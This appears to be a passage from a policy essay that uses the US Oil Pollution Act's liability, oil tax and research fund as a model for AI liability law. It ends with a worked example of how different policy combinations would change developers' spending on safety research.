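The United States has combined strict liability, a tax and public research to deal with oil spills since 1990. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act that year, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Under the Act, a company responsible for a spill must pay for the clean-up, the damage to nature and other people's economic losses, even if it took reasonable care. It has only a few defences, such as an act of war.

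The act also caps what companies owe. For an offshore rig, the original limit was $75 million plus all clean-up costs. The cap does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, which gives companies another reason to follow the rules. An AI law could likewise remove the liability cap for any developer that failed to do its required research.

A separate trust fund pays for urgent clean-up of oil spills and for losses that the responsible company doesn't cover. The fund's administrators then try to recover the money from that company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the fund held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year and could spend up to $1.5 billion on one spill. Its money has come mainly from a tax on oil, which began at 5 cents a barrel and later rose to 9 cents. Careful and careless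 companies pay the same tax rate, so the incentive to prevent spills has to come from liability and safety rules.

Research is a small part of the system. The act set up a federal research programme on preventing and cleaning up spills, and allowed it up to about $22 million a year from the fund, if Congress approved the spending. That is about 6% of the $362 million in interest the fund earned in 2024. In 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster reported that Congress had never provided half of the research money the act allowed.

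The tax has also been unreliable. It lapsed at the end of 1994, returned in 2006, and lapsed again for a year in 2019. KPMG's *“Oil spill tax” imposed under section 4611 expired on December 31, 2025* (2026) reports its third expiry. The fund could manage without the tax because its interest alone had recently exceeded its spending. A research programme that depended directly on such a tax would have had to stop and start.

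Liability was far more expensive in the worst spill, Deepwater Horizon. BP and others paid about $67 billion, and BP waived the cap on its liability. The Congressional Research Service points out that a similar spill by other companies could turn out differently. A smaller company might go bankrupt, leaving the fund with a bill far above its $1.5 billion limit.

Some companies tried to reduce their exposure to liability when the act was about to pass. Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would send less oil to the United States in tankers they owned or managed. Large AI developers could similarly license risky uses of their models to small companies with few assets, unless the law kept the developers liable.

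The act shows that a government can run all three policies together for decades, but also that research can easily become the smallest of them. Congress designed the fund mainly to pay for spills, so it could grow to billions of dollars without any increase in research spending. An AI law would need to reserve a definite amount for research instead of leaving it to compete with compensation each year.

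### How much research each combination would buy

The four developers in the earlier example each have a 10% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident. Suppose each could halve its own risk by spending $0.4 billion on research. The shared $2 billion programme would still halve the risk for all four. The table is for the case where the developers can pay for the accidents and don't cooperate voluntarily.

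| Policy | Each developer's own research | Shared research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $0.4bn | None | $1.6bn |
| Strict liability and a $0.2bn minimum each | $0.4bn | None | $1.6bn |
| Strict liability and a $0.6bn minimum each | $0.6bn | None | $2.4bn |
| A $0.2bn minimum that gives complete immunity | $0.2bn | None | $0.8bn |
| Strict liability and a $0.5bn levy each | $0.4bn | $2bn | $3.6bn |
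| Liability capped at $5bn and a $0.5bn levy each | None | $2bn | $2bn |

A minimum below what liability already encourages adds no research here, though it could under a negligence rule, as Kolstad and colleagues found. A higher minimum adds $0.8 billion in total. Because the developers remain liable, they have some reason to spend the extra money on work that reduces accidents instead of relabelling product development as safety research. The immunity in the fourth row removes that reason and cuts research to half of what liability alone would have produced.

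The levy adds the most because it pays for the shared programme without replacing the developers' own work. If the programme succeeds, each developer's risk falls to 5%. Halving that risk again through its own research saves a developer $0.5 billion, still more than the research's $0.4 billion cost. With the $5 billion cap, the same research would save at most $0.25 billion, so the developer wouldn't fund it.

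Very successful public research could also reduce private spending. If the shared programme cut each developer's risk from 10% to 2%, halving the remaining risk would save each developer only $0.2 billion, so each would stop its own $0.4 billion project. Total research spending would fall from $3.6 billion to $2 billion, but the public would be safer because each developer's yearly risk would be 2% instead of 2.5%.
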